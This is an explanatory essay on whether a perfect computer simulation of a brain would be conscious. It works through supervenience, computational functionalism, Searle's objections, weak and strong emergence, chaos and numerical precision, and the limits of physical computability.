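# Would a Perfect Simulation of a Brain Be Conscious?

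## The argument from perfect simulation

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an exact computer simulation of a conscious brain would itself be conscious. Philosophers have debated the question since at least 1980, when John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running the right program is not enough for having a mind. Nobody has yet built such a simulation of a human brain, so both sides rely mainly on arguments and thought experiments.

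The case for a conscious simulation starts from an ordinary scientific picture. A brain is a physical thing, its cells and molecules obey laws, and nothing else drives it. A program that tracked every one of those parts through every change would leave nothing out, and so it would not leave out experience either. In numbered form:

1. A brain's parts, their arrangement and their laws fix everything the brain does as a whole, consciousness included.
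2. A perfect simulation reproduces the states of those parts and their lawful changes.
3. Whatever reproduces these states and changes reproduces everything that they fix.
4. So a perfect simulation of a conscious brain is conscious.

The word "perfect" sets practical obstacles aside. If computers had too little memory or brain scanners were too crude, nobody could run the simulation, but that would not show what the simulation would be like if somebody did run it.

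### Consciousness and what fixes it

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, experience as it feels to the one who has it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, defines it by example, because researchers agree on no definition in terms of measurements, causes or effects. The sting of a pinch on the back of your hand has a felt character, as does humming a tune silently. Much of mental life lacks this character, including the early visual processing that works out an object's shape and your knowledge, five minutes ago, that pomegranates are red.

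Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which a mental state has when its information is available for reasoning, speech and action. A perfect simulation would show every outward sign of access. If we connected it to a simulated hand and pinched the hand, the program would compute the wince and the complaint that the original brain would have produced. Both sides can agree on this and still disagree about whether the simulation feels pain.

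Premise 1 is a supervenience claim. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same colours in the same places, because the arrangement of colours supervenes on the physical make-up of the canvas. It need not sell for the same price, since price also depends on who painted it. Under Premise 1, consciousness is like the colours, in that the physical state of the brain and the laws governing it completely determine the experience.

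The "cannot" in that definition has a stronger and a weaker sense. In the stronger sense, no possible world contains a physical copy of a conscious brain that lacks consciousness, which philosophers call a zombie. In the weaker sense, the actual laws of nature rule out zombies, though a world with different laws might contain one. Physicalists, who hold that everything in the concrete world is physical or depends wholly on the physical, need the stronger claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepts the weaker claim, including dualists, who take mind and matter to be distinct.

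The weaker claim is enough for the argument from simulation, because the brain and the computer exist under the same laws. The claim doesn't specify how the parts determine the experience. Consciousness could follow from the parts and their laws (weak emergence) or require a further law of its own (strong emergence).

### What a perfect simulation shares with a brain

A simulation is a process, usually on a computer, whose states represent the states of another system and change in step with them. In weather forecasting, for example, a computer holds numbers that stand for pressure, temperature and wind, and updates them using equations that describe the air. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) stress the observer's role. A climate model simulates a storm because somebody reads its variables as pressures and velocities, and a neural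 simulation simulates a brain because somebody reads its arrays of numbers as membrane potentials and synaptic strengths.

For the perfect case, a definition from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, will serve. Their report is a roadmap for copying particular brains into software. Write x(t) for the complete state of the brain at time t, and I for its input. The brain's laws then amount to a rule f that yields the next state:

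x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

The computer has states X(t) and a rule F of its own. A loose simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, within some tolerance. Sandberg and Bostrom set a stricter condition for what they call an emulation: F must be the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one translation between the two sets of states. If h is the translation that takes each brain state to its partner in the machine, the condition is

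F(I, h(x)) = h(f(I, x))

Translate a brain state into a machine state and let the machine take one step, or let the brain take the step first and then translate. Either way you arrive at the same machine state. (Sandberg and Bostrom keep the word "simulation" for models that capture only some of a system's properties, so the perfect simulation of premise 2 is an emulation in their vocabulary.)

The condition specifies the whole pattern of states and transitions but does not restrict what the states consist of. A voltage across a cell membrane can correspond to a string of charges in a memory chip, and the equation still holds.

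### From the duplicate to the program

The simulation can be compared with a duplicate of the brain, which is a second brain made of the same kinds of atoms in the same arrangement. If premise 1 is true, the duplicate of a conscious brain is also conscious, because it has everything that determined the original's experience.

Most physicalists accept premise 1, and so does Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that programs have minds. Searle says that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think: "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He allows that some other chemistry might also produce thought. Premise 1 fits his wider view too. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997) summarises that view as the claim that mental states are large-scale properties of neurons, much as solidity and liquidity are large-scale properties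 of molecules.

The dispute is about the step from the duplicate to the program, which supervenience on the physical does not cover. Supervenience guarantees that physically identical systems are mentally identical, but it implies nothing about whether physically different systems are mentally alike. A computer running a brain simulation differs physically from a brain in almost every respect. Physically different systems may still match mentally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a washing machine and a paper bag, which differ in nearly every physical respect but are mentally alike because neither has a mind.

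This gap is easy to miss because "reproduces" can mean two things in the numbered argument. A duplicate reproduces the brain's states by having them, while a simulation does so by having other states that stand for them and change in step. Premise 2 is plausible if "reproduces" means standing for, but Premise 3 is obvious only if it means having. Anyone who wants to keep a single meaning throughout has to add the claim that consciousness depends only on the pattern of states and changes, which the simulation shares with the brain.

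The missing claim is computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever material is used. Computational functionalists think being conscious is like sorting a list of names in this respect. If a laptop and a person with a box of index cards follow the same sorting procedure, both have really sorted the names.

The view is narrower than functionalism in general, which defines mental states by their causal roles but does not require those roles to be computational. A titanium pump can fill the causal role of a heart, for example, but that role is to move blood, not to compute.

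The usual defence of functionalism is that creatures with very different bodies could share the same mental states. Schwitzgebel notes that octopuses plausibly feel pain with nervous systems very different from ours, and that aliens with hydraulic innards might too, so pain can hardly depend on the fine detail of human neurons. This is decent evidence that more than one kind of body can support pain, but it falls well short of showing that any material can, so long as it runs the right program. Chandaria and colleagues warn against inferring the second claim from the first.

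They also trace part of the view's popularity among computer scientists to a neighbouring argument from physics. The physical Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can simulate the evolution of any physical system as accurately as one likes. Brains are physical systems, so, the argument runs, a computer can do whatever a brain does. Chandaria and colleagues find three separate claims in this reasoning, each open to dispute:

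- The brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle.
- Hardware that someone could physically build could run the simulation.
- The simulation preserves whatever organisation mental states depend on.

Doubts about computability count against premise 2. Doubts about hardware are irrelevant because the simulation is perfect by stipulation. The claim about organisation restates premise 3, which the Church–Turing thesis does not support.

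Searle's most quoted objection challenges that point. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, because the computer represents rain without producing any. In the same way, a simulated brain might represent experience without having any.

This is an objection to premise 3, and making the simulation more accurate does not answer it. In an interview with Almond (2009), Searle considered a brain scanned in as much detail as anyone could want and then run on a computer. He said his answer would be the same whether the simulation went down to neurons or to subatomic particles. The 1980 article was mainly about understanding, but as Schwitzgebel points out, Searle extended the case to consciousness in later work.

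Kanai and Ma reply that nobody can infer "it is not conscious" from "it is a simulation" without saying which feature relevant to consciousness the simulation lacks. That seems right, and it leaves premise 3 neither proved nor refuted. Their positive result is that if consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organisation, then a simulation that physically realises the same organisation is conscious too.

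The two camps do not correspond to materialism and dualism. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that experiences are properties in addition to the physical ones, but he defends the possibility of conscious AI. These views are consistent because a law of nature could tie experience to a system's organisation, whatever the system is made of. Searle treats consciousness as a biological phenomenon and accuses his opponents of dualism in return, arguing that only a dualist would think the brain's actual matter irrelevant to the mind.

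### Where the argument is used

Premise 3, or something close to it, does quiet work in arguments about other subjects. The best known is the simulation argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

- Humanity will probably never reach a stage at which it has mastered most possible technology.
- Very few civilisations that reach that stage will want to run simulations of people.
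- Most people with experiences like ours live in a simulation.

The argument starts by assuming what Bostrom calls substrate independence, the idea that minds do not depend on one particular material. On this view, a silicon computer that runs the right computations can have experiences, just as a carbon-based brain can.

The simulation argument is no evidence that simulated minds can be conscious, because Bostrom assumes that they can. If simulated people felt nothing, they would not count among people with experiences like ours, however many of them the computers ran. Anyone who felt a pinch could then conclude that they were not simulated, which would rule out the third possibility, that we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

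Proposals for brain emulation rely on the same step but treat it as an engineering goal. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a plan to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. They distinguish a brain emulator, which models the brain's states and dynamics at a fairly fine grain, from a mind emulation, which is detailed and correct enough "to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind". The dispute over premise 3 is about whether any brain emulator could also be a mind emulation. The 2007 Oxford workshop that led to their roadmap deliberately set aside the theory of mind.

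Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, wants to replicate subjective experience as well as cognitive function. It acknowledges that the tests for success depend heavily on assumptions in the philosophy of mind.

Emulation appeals partly because it seems to let builders recreate a conscious brain without first explaining consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that builders would need only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which its state changes. They think it entirely possible that scientists could learn all of this and still have no insight into how the parts produce consciousness. In a commentary on their roadmap, Shores (2009) puts physicalism first among its philosophical assumptions. The plan needs an assumption of this kind because builders who cannot explain how consciousness arises have to trust that reproducing the parts will produce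 it.

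## Weak and strong emergence

Builders who expect a copied brain to be conscious are relying on premise 1, the claim that a brain's parts, their arrangement and their laws fix everything about the whole. How much we must assume to accept that premise depends on how consciousness emerges from the parts. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) starts from two rough marks of anything emergent. Underlying processes constitute and generate it, yet it is somehow autonomous from them. A tornado consists only of air and water molecules, but it holds together and travels as a unit. Weak and strong emergence are two accounts of how something can have both marks.

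### Deriving the whole from the parts

Bedau defines weak emergence for a system of many small parts. A microstate is the state of the parts at a given moment. A macrostate is a larger-scale feature that consists entirely of facts about the parts, such as the shape of a cloud. A rule D, which Bedau calls the microdynamic, takes each microstate to the next. A macrostate P is then weakly emergent if it meets two conditions:

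- P follows from D, the starting state and any later influences from outside.
- The only way to derive P is by simulation, which means applying D to the starting state, then to the result, and so on.

The second condition rules out shortcuts. With a simple enough formula, you can work out where a planet will be in a thousand years about as easily as where it will be tomorrow, but the work of predicting a weakly emergent macrostate grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead you look.

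Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and each with eight neighbours. At every step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. A live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. The pattern known as a glider starts with five live cells, marked # here:

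```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the live cell in the top row and the one at the left end of the row of three die, because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours each and survive. Two dead cells, one at the left of the second row and one below the middle of the row of three, have exactly three live neighbours and come alive. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further down and one cell further right. The rule concerns only single cells and their neighbours, not shapes or movement, but the glider's travel follows from it completely.

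A lone glider on an empty grid fails Bedau's second condition, because its first four steps are enough to predict the rest. After 4,000 steps, for example, it will have moved 1,000 cells along the diagonal. A better case is the R pentomino, another pattern of five live cells, which throws off gliders and debris in all directions. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau concedes that he has no proof that a shortcut is impossible here. There is a proof for Life in general. Conway showed that gliders and a few other patterns can form a universal computer, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle.

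Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, defines weak emergence differently. He counts a phenomenon as weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the rules for the parts, so the glider qualifies. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that Bedau's definition is about what we can know, since it depends on what can be derived and how. Bedau replies that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to go through the steps, so the need for simulation isn't a human limitation. This disagreement matters little for premise 1, which requires only Bedau's first condition. If the facts about the whole follow from the facts about the parts, the parts fix the whole, whether or not anyone has a quicker way of working it out.

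### The contact angle of a droplet

Wetness, the property in Searle's rainstorm, is emergent in this sense too. No single water molecule wets anything. Physicists measure how well a liquid wets a solid by its contact angle, the angle between the solid and the edge of a droplet resting on it, measured through the liquid. Below 90° the liquid wets the surface and tends to spread, and above 90° it beads up. Young's equation relates the angle θ to three surface energies, each of which is the energy cost of a unit area of boundary between two substances:

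γ(solid–vapour) = γ(solid–liquid) + γ(liquid–vapour) × cos θ

If a dry surface has more energy than a wet one, cos θ is positive and the contact angle is below 90°. All these quantities are collective properties of large numbers of molecules.

In *Strain-Dependent Wetting of Graphene*, Lim, Advincula and colleagues (2026) calculated the contact angle of water on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, from the behaviour of atoms. Measured angles range from 10° to 143°, partly because of contamination and differences in what lies under the sheet. The team used molecular dynamics, which repeatedly calculates the forces on every atom and moves the atoms a tiny distance accordingly. A machine-learning model trained to reproduce quantum-mechanical calculations supplied the forces. The simulated systems contained up to 23,000 atoms, and one droplet had 4,680 water molecules.

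The angle was not an input to the program. The researchers averaged the positions of the droplet's surface and of the graphene over time and measured the angle where the two met. Very small droplets have slightly different angles from large ones, so the researchers simulated several sizes and extrapolated to a droplet of unlimited size. The result was 72.1 ± 1.5°, which means water wets clean, free-standing graphene weakly.

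Young's equation converts that angle into a difference of 22.9 ± 1.9 millinewtons per metre between the surface energies of dry and wet graphene. An earlier experiment on graphene attached to glass gave 32 ± 8. The two ranges only just overlap, and the glass may account for some of the discrepancy, so the comparison is a modest check on the simulation.

In *On the Water-Carbon Interaction for Use in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Graphite*, Werder, Walther and colleagues (2003) adjusted the attraction between water and carbon until their simulated droplets met the surface at 86°, the angle experimenters had measured on graphite in 1940. The simulation is useful for other purposes, but because the researchers fitted it to that angle, the match is no evidence that the angle can be derived from the atoms.

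Lim and colleagues also found a result that a simple calculation would have missed. Stretching the graphene by 2% in each direction spreads out its carbon atoms, and a calculation based on their spacing predicts that the surface-energy difference will fall by about 4%. In the simulation it fell by nearly 67%, and the contact angle of a 1,000-molecule droplet rose from 74.3° to 84.8°. This is partly because a free sheet of graphene ripples with heat, and stretching it changes the ripples. When the team held the carbon atoms still, the droplet's contact angle on stretched graphene rose only to 80.8°. This is the sort of case Bedau has in mind, though it doesn't prove that simulation is the only way to get the answer.

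Lim and colleagues' simulated droplets did not wet the computer, just as simulating a rainstorm, in Searle's example, leaves a computer dry. Bedau defines weak emergence in terms of simulation, but he treats simulation as a way of deriving that a system has some property. Deriving this is different from having the property, so simulating a weakly emergent property need not produce it. The droplet simulation supports the wetness version of premise 1, that water molecules and their laws fix whether water wets a surface, but it does not support premise 3.

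### When the parts are not enough

Lim and colleagues could calculate a contact angle from the positions of their atoms because a contact angle is defined geometrically. Once you know where all the molecules are, you need no further law to determine whether the droplet has one. Consciousness has no agreed definition of this kind, which leaves open the possibility that it is strongly emergent and depends on a further law.

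Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, illustrates the difficulty with a prediction about pain. If neuroscientists know that certain nerve fibres, C-fibres, will be active in Jones's body at noon, and that anyone whose C-fibres are active feels pain, they can predict that Jones will be in pain at noon. But they could not have learned that C-fibre activity is linked to pain from information about nerves alone. Similarly, a perfect simulation of Jones would give the activity of every fibre at noon, but its users would still need to know how that activity relates to pain.

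If "pain" simply meant a state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes avoidance, researchers could look for the neural state that fills this role and conclude that Jones was in pain. Kim calls this functional reduction. He argues that reducing pain to a brain process would require it, but he does not claim that it works for pain. The alternative, strong emergence, is to accept the link between fibres and pain as a basic fact about nature.

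The philosopher C. D. Broad gave the idea its classic form in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). He called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave separately or in other combinations. A clock has no emergent properties, because someone who had never seen one could predict its behaviour from its construction and the general laws of mechanics. Silver chloride seemed different to him. The silver, the chlorine and their arrangement completely determine its properties, but as far as he knew, the law linking them to those properties applied to silver chloride alone, and chemists could discover it only by studying samples.

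Broad also used water as an example, since its properties had no known connection with those of hydrogen and oxygen. Researchers have since calculated the behaviour of water from the physics of its atoms in many studies, including one by Lim and colleagues. But Broad presented chemistry as an open question and claimed a firm conclusion only about sensed qualities such as redness and heat. He argued that, whatever physicists may discover about matter, "trans-physical" laws are needed to connect physical events with the qualities people experience. The calculations therefore weaken his chemical examples but not his argument about experience.

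Chalmers takes a similar view and thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. His reasons are that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains apparently could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that zombies, beings physically identical to us but without consciousness, seem to involve no contradiction. Both reasons rest on judgements about what someone could deduce or coherently conceive, and physicalists dispute those judgements.

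Even if Chalmers is right that consciousness is strongly emergent, a duplicate of a conscious brain would still be conscious. This is because physical states are linked to experiences by what he calls fundamental psychophysical laws, which do not follow from physics. Kim gives anyone who believes in emergence a reason to agree about the duplicate. If the same neural state sometimes came with pain and sometimes did not, for no reason, there would be no point in saying that pain emerged from that state rather than from another.

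*Ontological Novelty, Emergence, and the Mind-Body Problem* uses the image of God creating the world to contrast physicalism with strong emergentism. For a physicalist, God needed only to create the basic physical things and their laws, arrange those things at the Big Bang, and let the universe run. For a strong emergentist, God also had to create mental properties and the laws connecting them to physical ones.

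### Kim's objection to downward causation

If experience is something extra, does it affect anything? In downward causation, a property of the whole influences the whole's own parts, as when a pain changes which neurons fire. Kim thinks emergentism "cannot live without downward causation but it cannot live with it either". Without it, emergent properties have no effects, and it is hard to see why their emergence would matter.

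Strong emergentists who say that consciousness affects the brain face a problem of overdetermination. Suppose that Jones's pain emerges from a neural state N, and that the pain makes Jones pull a hand away by causing a later neural state, N*. If the ordinary laws of physics hold throughout Jones's brain, N is already enough to cause N*. So N* has two causes, each sufficient on its own, and the pain looks superfluous. An emergentist can avoid this by denying that N is enough. But then the laws that govern particles everywhere else are incomplete inside brains, and neurons sometimes behave in ways that those laws alone would not produce.

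Chalmers finds nothing incoherent in this but knows of no definite example. He suggests that one is most likely to be found in quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, a quantum system evolves according to one equation until someone measures it, and then jumps in a way the equation does not describe. If only certain large-scale arrangements count as measurements, then a law about wholes governs how their parts behave. One version of this view holds that consciousness causes the jump.

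Bedau calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders support it with the same few papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which were already about 25 years old in 1997. This is fair evidence that scientists were not using the idea, but not that the idea is false. It also counts more against emergent influences on behaviour than against Chalmers's psychophysical laws, which need not change how any particle moves.

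### Three possibilities for the simulation

If consciousness is strongly emergent, the implications for a simulated brain depend on whether consciousness affects the brain's behaviour. There are therefore three cases to consider: weak emergence, strong emergence with an effect on behaviour, and strong emergence without one.

**If consciousness is weakly emergent**, Premise 1 holds as stated, without special laws about experience. Wilson (2024) argues in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* that some cases of consciousness plausibly are weakly emergent, in her own sense of the term, which is compatible with physicalism. Bedau doubts that anyone could get good evidence that consciousness is weakly emergent, and thinks philosophical puzzles about it would remain even if someone did.

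This case supports the defender of perfect simulation less than it may seem to. Someone who ran the simulation could in principle derive that the original brain was in pain, as Lim and colleagues derived that a real droplet would have a contact angle of about 72°, but this would not settle whether the computer was in pain. If pain is like a contact angle, the computer could calculate it without having it. If pain is instead a causal role of the kind Kim describes, the answer would depend on whether anything in the computer really filled that role.

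**Consciousness is strongly emergent and affects behaviour.** In this case, premise 1 holds only if "their laws" includes the extra laws that apply when matter forms a conscious brain. If those laws are excluded, premise 2 fails as well. In the notation used earlier, f is the rule by which the brain's state changes, and g is the rule that programmers would get from the laws of the parts alone. The two rules agree wherever consciousness makes no difference, so a simulation built on g would match the brain until consciousness first made a difference. At that point, a neuron that g leaves just short of firing might fire in the real brain. The simulation would then be working from the wrong state, and since small differences can grow, the simulated person might eventually say or do something that the original never would.

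An experiment could in principle detect this drift, though researchers would first have to rule out an ordinary programming mistake. They could then try to repair the simulation. Chalmers points out that one could write new, very complicated low-level laws to cover the special configurations. If those laws were computable, a program that included them would match the brain again. But the added code would calculate the effect of experience on neurons, and it could apparently do so without any experience. Matching the brain's behaviour would therefore restore premise 2 but would not affect premise 3.

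**Consciousness is strongly emergent and affects nothing.** Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. The laws of the parts are now a complete guide to what the brain does, so a simulation built on them would never drift. Premise 1 still holds if we count the psychophysical laws among the laws of nature, and premise 2 holds without them. Everything then depends on what those laws are like. Two candidates are:

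- Any system with this pattern of interactions has this experience.
- Any system of living cells with this pattern of interactions has this experience.

The computer is conscious under the first law, provided that it has the pattern and does not merely represent it, but not under the second. Chalmers favours a law of the first kind and defends it with thought experiments about replacing neurons. Others tie experience to matter, or to what living cells do. Chandaria and colleagues assume that experience depends on organisation, ask how fine-grained that organisation must be, and treat a requirement for particular materials as an added constraint.

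Ordinary brain research cannot distinguish between these two laws, because every human brain has both the living cells and the pattern. Running the simulation would not distinguish between them either, because both laws predict the same behaviour, including whatever the simulation reports about its own experience.

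## How exact a simulation can be

Both of those laws assume that a computer could match the brain's behaviour, as does premise 2, that a perfect simulation reproduces the brain's states and their lawful changes. Searle accepts in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that computers can simulate a brain in the same sense that they can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. But those simulations are rough, and some physicists and mathematicians doubt that a brain can be simulated exactly, even in principle.

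### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, defined perfect simulation in terms of experiments. He paired each way of preparing the original system with a way of preparing the computer, and each measurement and possible result on the original with a measurement and result on the computer. The computer perfectly simulates the system if, under some program, every possible experiment on the computer gives the paired results with the same probabilities as on the original. If we count the voltage of each neuron among the measurements, the definition covers the inside of a brain as well as its behaviour. Unlike Sandberg and Bostrom's condition, it also applies when the laws of nature give only probabilities for what happens next.

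According to Deutsch's principle, a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical object that people could experiment on. In a computer that works by finite means, only a finite part changes at each step, and a finite rule determines that change from the state of a finite part. A brain is a finite object that people can experiment on, so premise 2 follows from the principle.

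The principle is easily confused with the mathematical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that someone could compute by following explicit rules. The thesis applies to storms or brains only if what they do amounts to following such rules. If a device could report, within a fixed time, whether any given program will ever halt, it would do something no Turing machine can do. No Turing machine could therefore simulate it, but the mathematical thesis would still be true. Deutsch sees nothing inconsistent in a physical theory that predicts such a device. Experimenters could test the theory, because an ordinary computer might finish running a program that the device had predicted would never halt. Whether physical systems stay within the limits of Turing machines is therefore a question for physics. Searle says it follows "trivially" from Church's thesis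 that computers can simulate brains, but this is true only if a set of explicit steps can describe what brains do.

In classical physics, a Turing machine fails Deutsch's test. A particle's position can take any value in a continuous range, but a Turing machine's possible inputs form a list, and no list can include every value in a continuous range. Deutsch showed that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any realistic system whose possible states are combinations of a finite number of basic ones. The physics of black holes suggests that ordinary objects are systems of this kind, because only a finite number of distinguishable states fit inside a surface of a given area. For a sphere just big enough to hold a brain, the limit is roughly e^(10^68) states. Deutsch still left open whether nature obeys the principle.

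Many physicists rely on the weaker physical Church–Turing thesis, which requires only close approximation. Wolpert (2024) reports in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* that nobody has proposed an experiment on a fully specified closed system whose result would be theoretically impossible to compute in advance.

### Three standards of exactness

A simulation that falls short of perfection may still match its original in one of these ways:

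- The same trajectory: the simulation goes through the same states as the original, in the same order and at the same times.
- The same statistics: over a long run, or over many runs, each kind of state occurs as often in the simulation as in the original.
- Possible behaviour: the simulation does something that the original might have done if its random noise had been slightly different.

If the original person's answers to a question varied, a simulated person who always gave the same plausible answer would match what the original might say on one occasion, but not how often the original would give each answer.

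The distinction between trajectories and statistics matters most in chaotic systems, where a tiny difference between two states grows exponentially until the states no longer resemble each other. Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, solved the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables, twice on the same computer, changing only the error tolerance from 10^−8 to 10^−9. At time 50, the first variable was about 2.04 in one run and −3.41 in the other, and the two runs did not agree on a single digit of any variable. But plots of the two runs looked the same. Corless says that the share of time the system spends in each region is also largely unaffected by small disturbances.

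His explanation is that each run exactly solves the Lorenz equations with a small, continual disturbance added. In the first run the disturbance never exceeded about 0.00016. Real systems are also disturbed all the time, for example by trucks passing the laboratory, so a model would be useless if all its statistics were sensitive to small disturbances. So it is reasonable to expect good statistics from a good simulation, but Corless notes that nobody has fully explained why long runs usually get the statistics right.

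### The doubling map

One very simple chaotic system shows how badly they can come out. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole part. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.6, which becomes 1.2 and then 0.2. In symbols, the rule is

x → 2x mod 1

Each step doubles the number and any error in it. The smallest error ordinary computers allow is about one part in 10^16. After 53 steps, an error of that size grows to 2^53 × 10^−16, or about 0.9, so the computed number is useless as an estimate of the true one.

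From almost every starting number, the true sequence spreads evenly between 0 and 1, spending a tenth of its time in each tenth of the range. This even spread is a statistical property of the whole sequence and follows from the rule, so it is emergent in the weak sense. It disappears on an ordinary computer. The table shows what happens to a sequence that starts at 0.1, a special case whose exact values are easy to check because they repeat every four steps.

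| Step | Exact value | Value on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 (to 16 digits) |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.40625 |
| 51 | 0.8 | 0.8125 |
| 52 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| 53 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 54 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 56 | 0.6 | 0 |

The computer works in binary, so it cannot store 0.1 exactly. It stores a nearby fraction whose denominator is 2^55. Each doubling removes one factor of 2 from the denominator, so after 55 doublings the result is a whole number, which the rule turns into 0, and it stays at 0 from then on.

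*When Chaos Meets Computers* (Li, 2018) proved that the map reaches zero from every starting number in standard double-precision arithmetic, in about 53 steps on average and never more than 1,074. The computer makes no rounding errors, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* (Ah-Weng and Coveney, 2026), the same map reached zero within 149 steps from all of the roughly one billion starting numbers in the common 32-bit format.

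They also tested maps in which rounding does occur. For one of these, x → 4x(1 − x), the statistics were most accurate after 95 steps, and their error eventually grew to about 200 times what it was then. Extra precision didn't always help. The final error rose from about 0.016 with 23 binary digits to about 0.097 with 24. Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest that these errors may be smaller in systems with many variables, which would help to explain why low-precision weather and climate models have worked well. This is encouraging for simulating a brain, which has an enormous number of variables, but it doesn't guarantee that the simulation would be accurate.

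These failures show that a careless simulation can lose an emergent property altogether, but not that a careful one must. A programmer who knows the starting number exactly and wants the first thousand steps of the doubling map can store about a thousand extra binary digits. If only the statistics matter, the programmer can instead add a random binary digit to the end of the number after each doubling, which restores the even spread.

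### Continuous quantities and noise

The voltage across a cell membrane seems to vary continuously, but a digital computer can store only a limited number of its digits. If consciousness or thought depended on all the digits, premise 2 would fail for digital computers. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) notes that one could extend the theory of computation to continuous quantities, but thinks this is unnecessary. A digital simulation can follow a continuous process to any desired precision. Chaos may amplify the remaining error, but random noise in the brain already disturbs the fine digits. A mental process that worked only if the tenth decimal place had exactly the right value would not work in a real brain. Chalmers concludes that a digital simulation may not do exactly what the brain did on a given occasion, but will do something the brain might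 have done "had background noise been a little different".

This is a good reply, and the argument from simulation only needs the simulation to behave in a way the brain could have behaved. Suppose the random jostling of molecules in your brain leads you to order tea, and slightly different jostling would have led you to order coffee. You would have been conscious either way. A simulation that ordered coffee would not reproduce your brain's actual trajectory, but it would reproduce one your brain could easily have taken. Premise 1 applies to both the actual trajectory and the possible one.

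The doubling map does show that the reply works only if the simulation's errors behave like the brain's noise. Rounding and cutting off digits are deterministic, and they can push a system in the same direction every time. In the doubling map, the computer fills the missing digits with zeros, whereas noise would fill them with a random mixture of zeros and ones. The builders of a careful brain simulation would therefore add noise and check that the simulation's statistics did not depend on the precision of the arithmetic.

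### The cost of simulating quantum systems

An exact simulation of a brain's particles would have to follow quantum mechanics, which takes an enormous amount of computation on an ordinary computer. For a group of particles that each have two basic states, up and down, quantum mechanics assigns a number called an amplitude to every combination of ups and downs. The squared size of the amplitude gives the probability of finding that combination. Two particles have four combinations, three have eight, and n have 2^n. For 300 particles, that is about 10^90 amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

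In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1982) asked for an exact simulation on a computer whose size grows only in proportion to the region of space and time it simulates. A computer that stores every quantum amplitude can't meet this requirement, because doubling the number of particles squares the number of amplitudes.

Feynman pointed out that ordinary probabilities raise a similar problem, since a list of the probabilities of every arrangement of many particles would also be far too long. A computer can avoid storing that list by making random choices, so that over many runs each outcome occurs as often as it does in nature. This method does not work for quantum mechanics in general, because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel each other out.

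Feynman's solution was to build the computer itself from quantum parts. Such a machine would not need to list the amplitudes, because its own parts would have them. He believed that a suitable class of quantum machines could imitate any quantum system, though he had not worked out the details. Lloyd (1996) showed that a quantum computer can simulate other quantum systems efficiently if their parts interact only locally.

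None of this is a problem for premise 2, which sets no limit on memory or time. With enough of both, an ordinary computer could calculate all the amplitudes as accurately as anyone wished. How much these requirements matter in practice depends on whether a brain simulation needs to model the quantum level.

### Could physics be non-computable?

A more serious problem would arise if a brain depended on something that no program could calculate, even with unlimited memory and time. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a familiar law of physics, the equation that describes waves such as sound, can in a sense lead from a computable state to a non-computable one. They constructed a starting wave that a program can compute to any desired accuracy, but no program can do the same for the wave's later form.

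But their starting wave is very unusual, with ever finer wrinkles that come together as the wave converges on a point. If the starting wave is smooth enough, its later form is computable. Nobody could prepare the wrinkled wave in a laboratory, since that would require unlimited precision, and in a brain noise would blur the wrinkles. The result is a reason not to assume that every equation in physics is computable, but it gives no reason to think that brains do anything non-computable.

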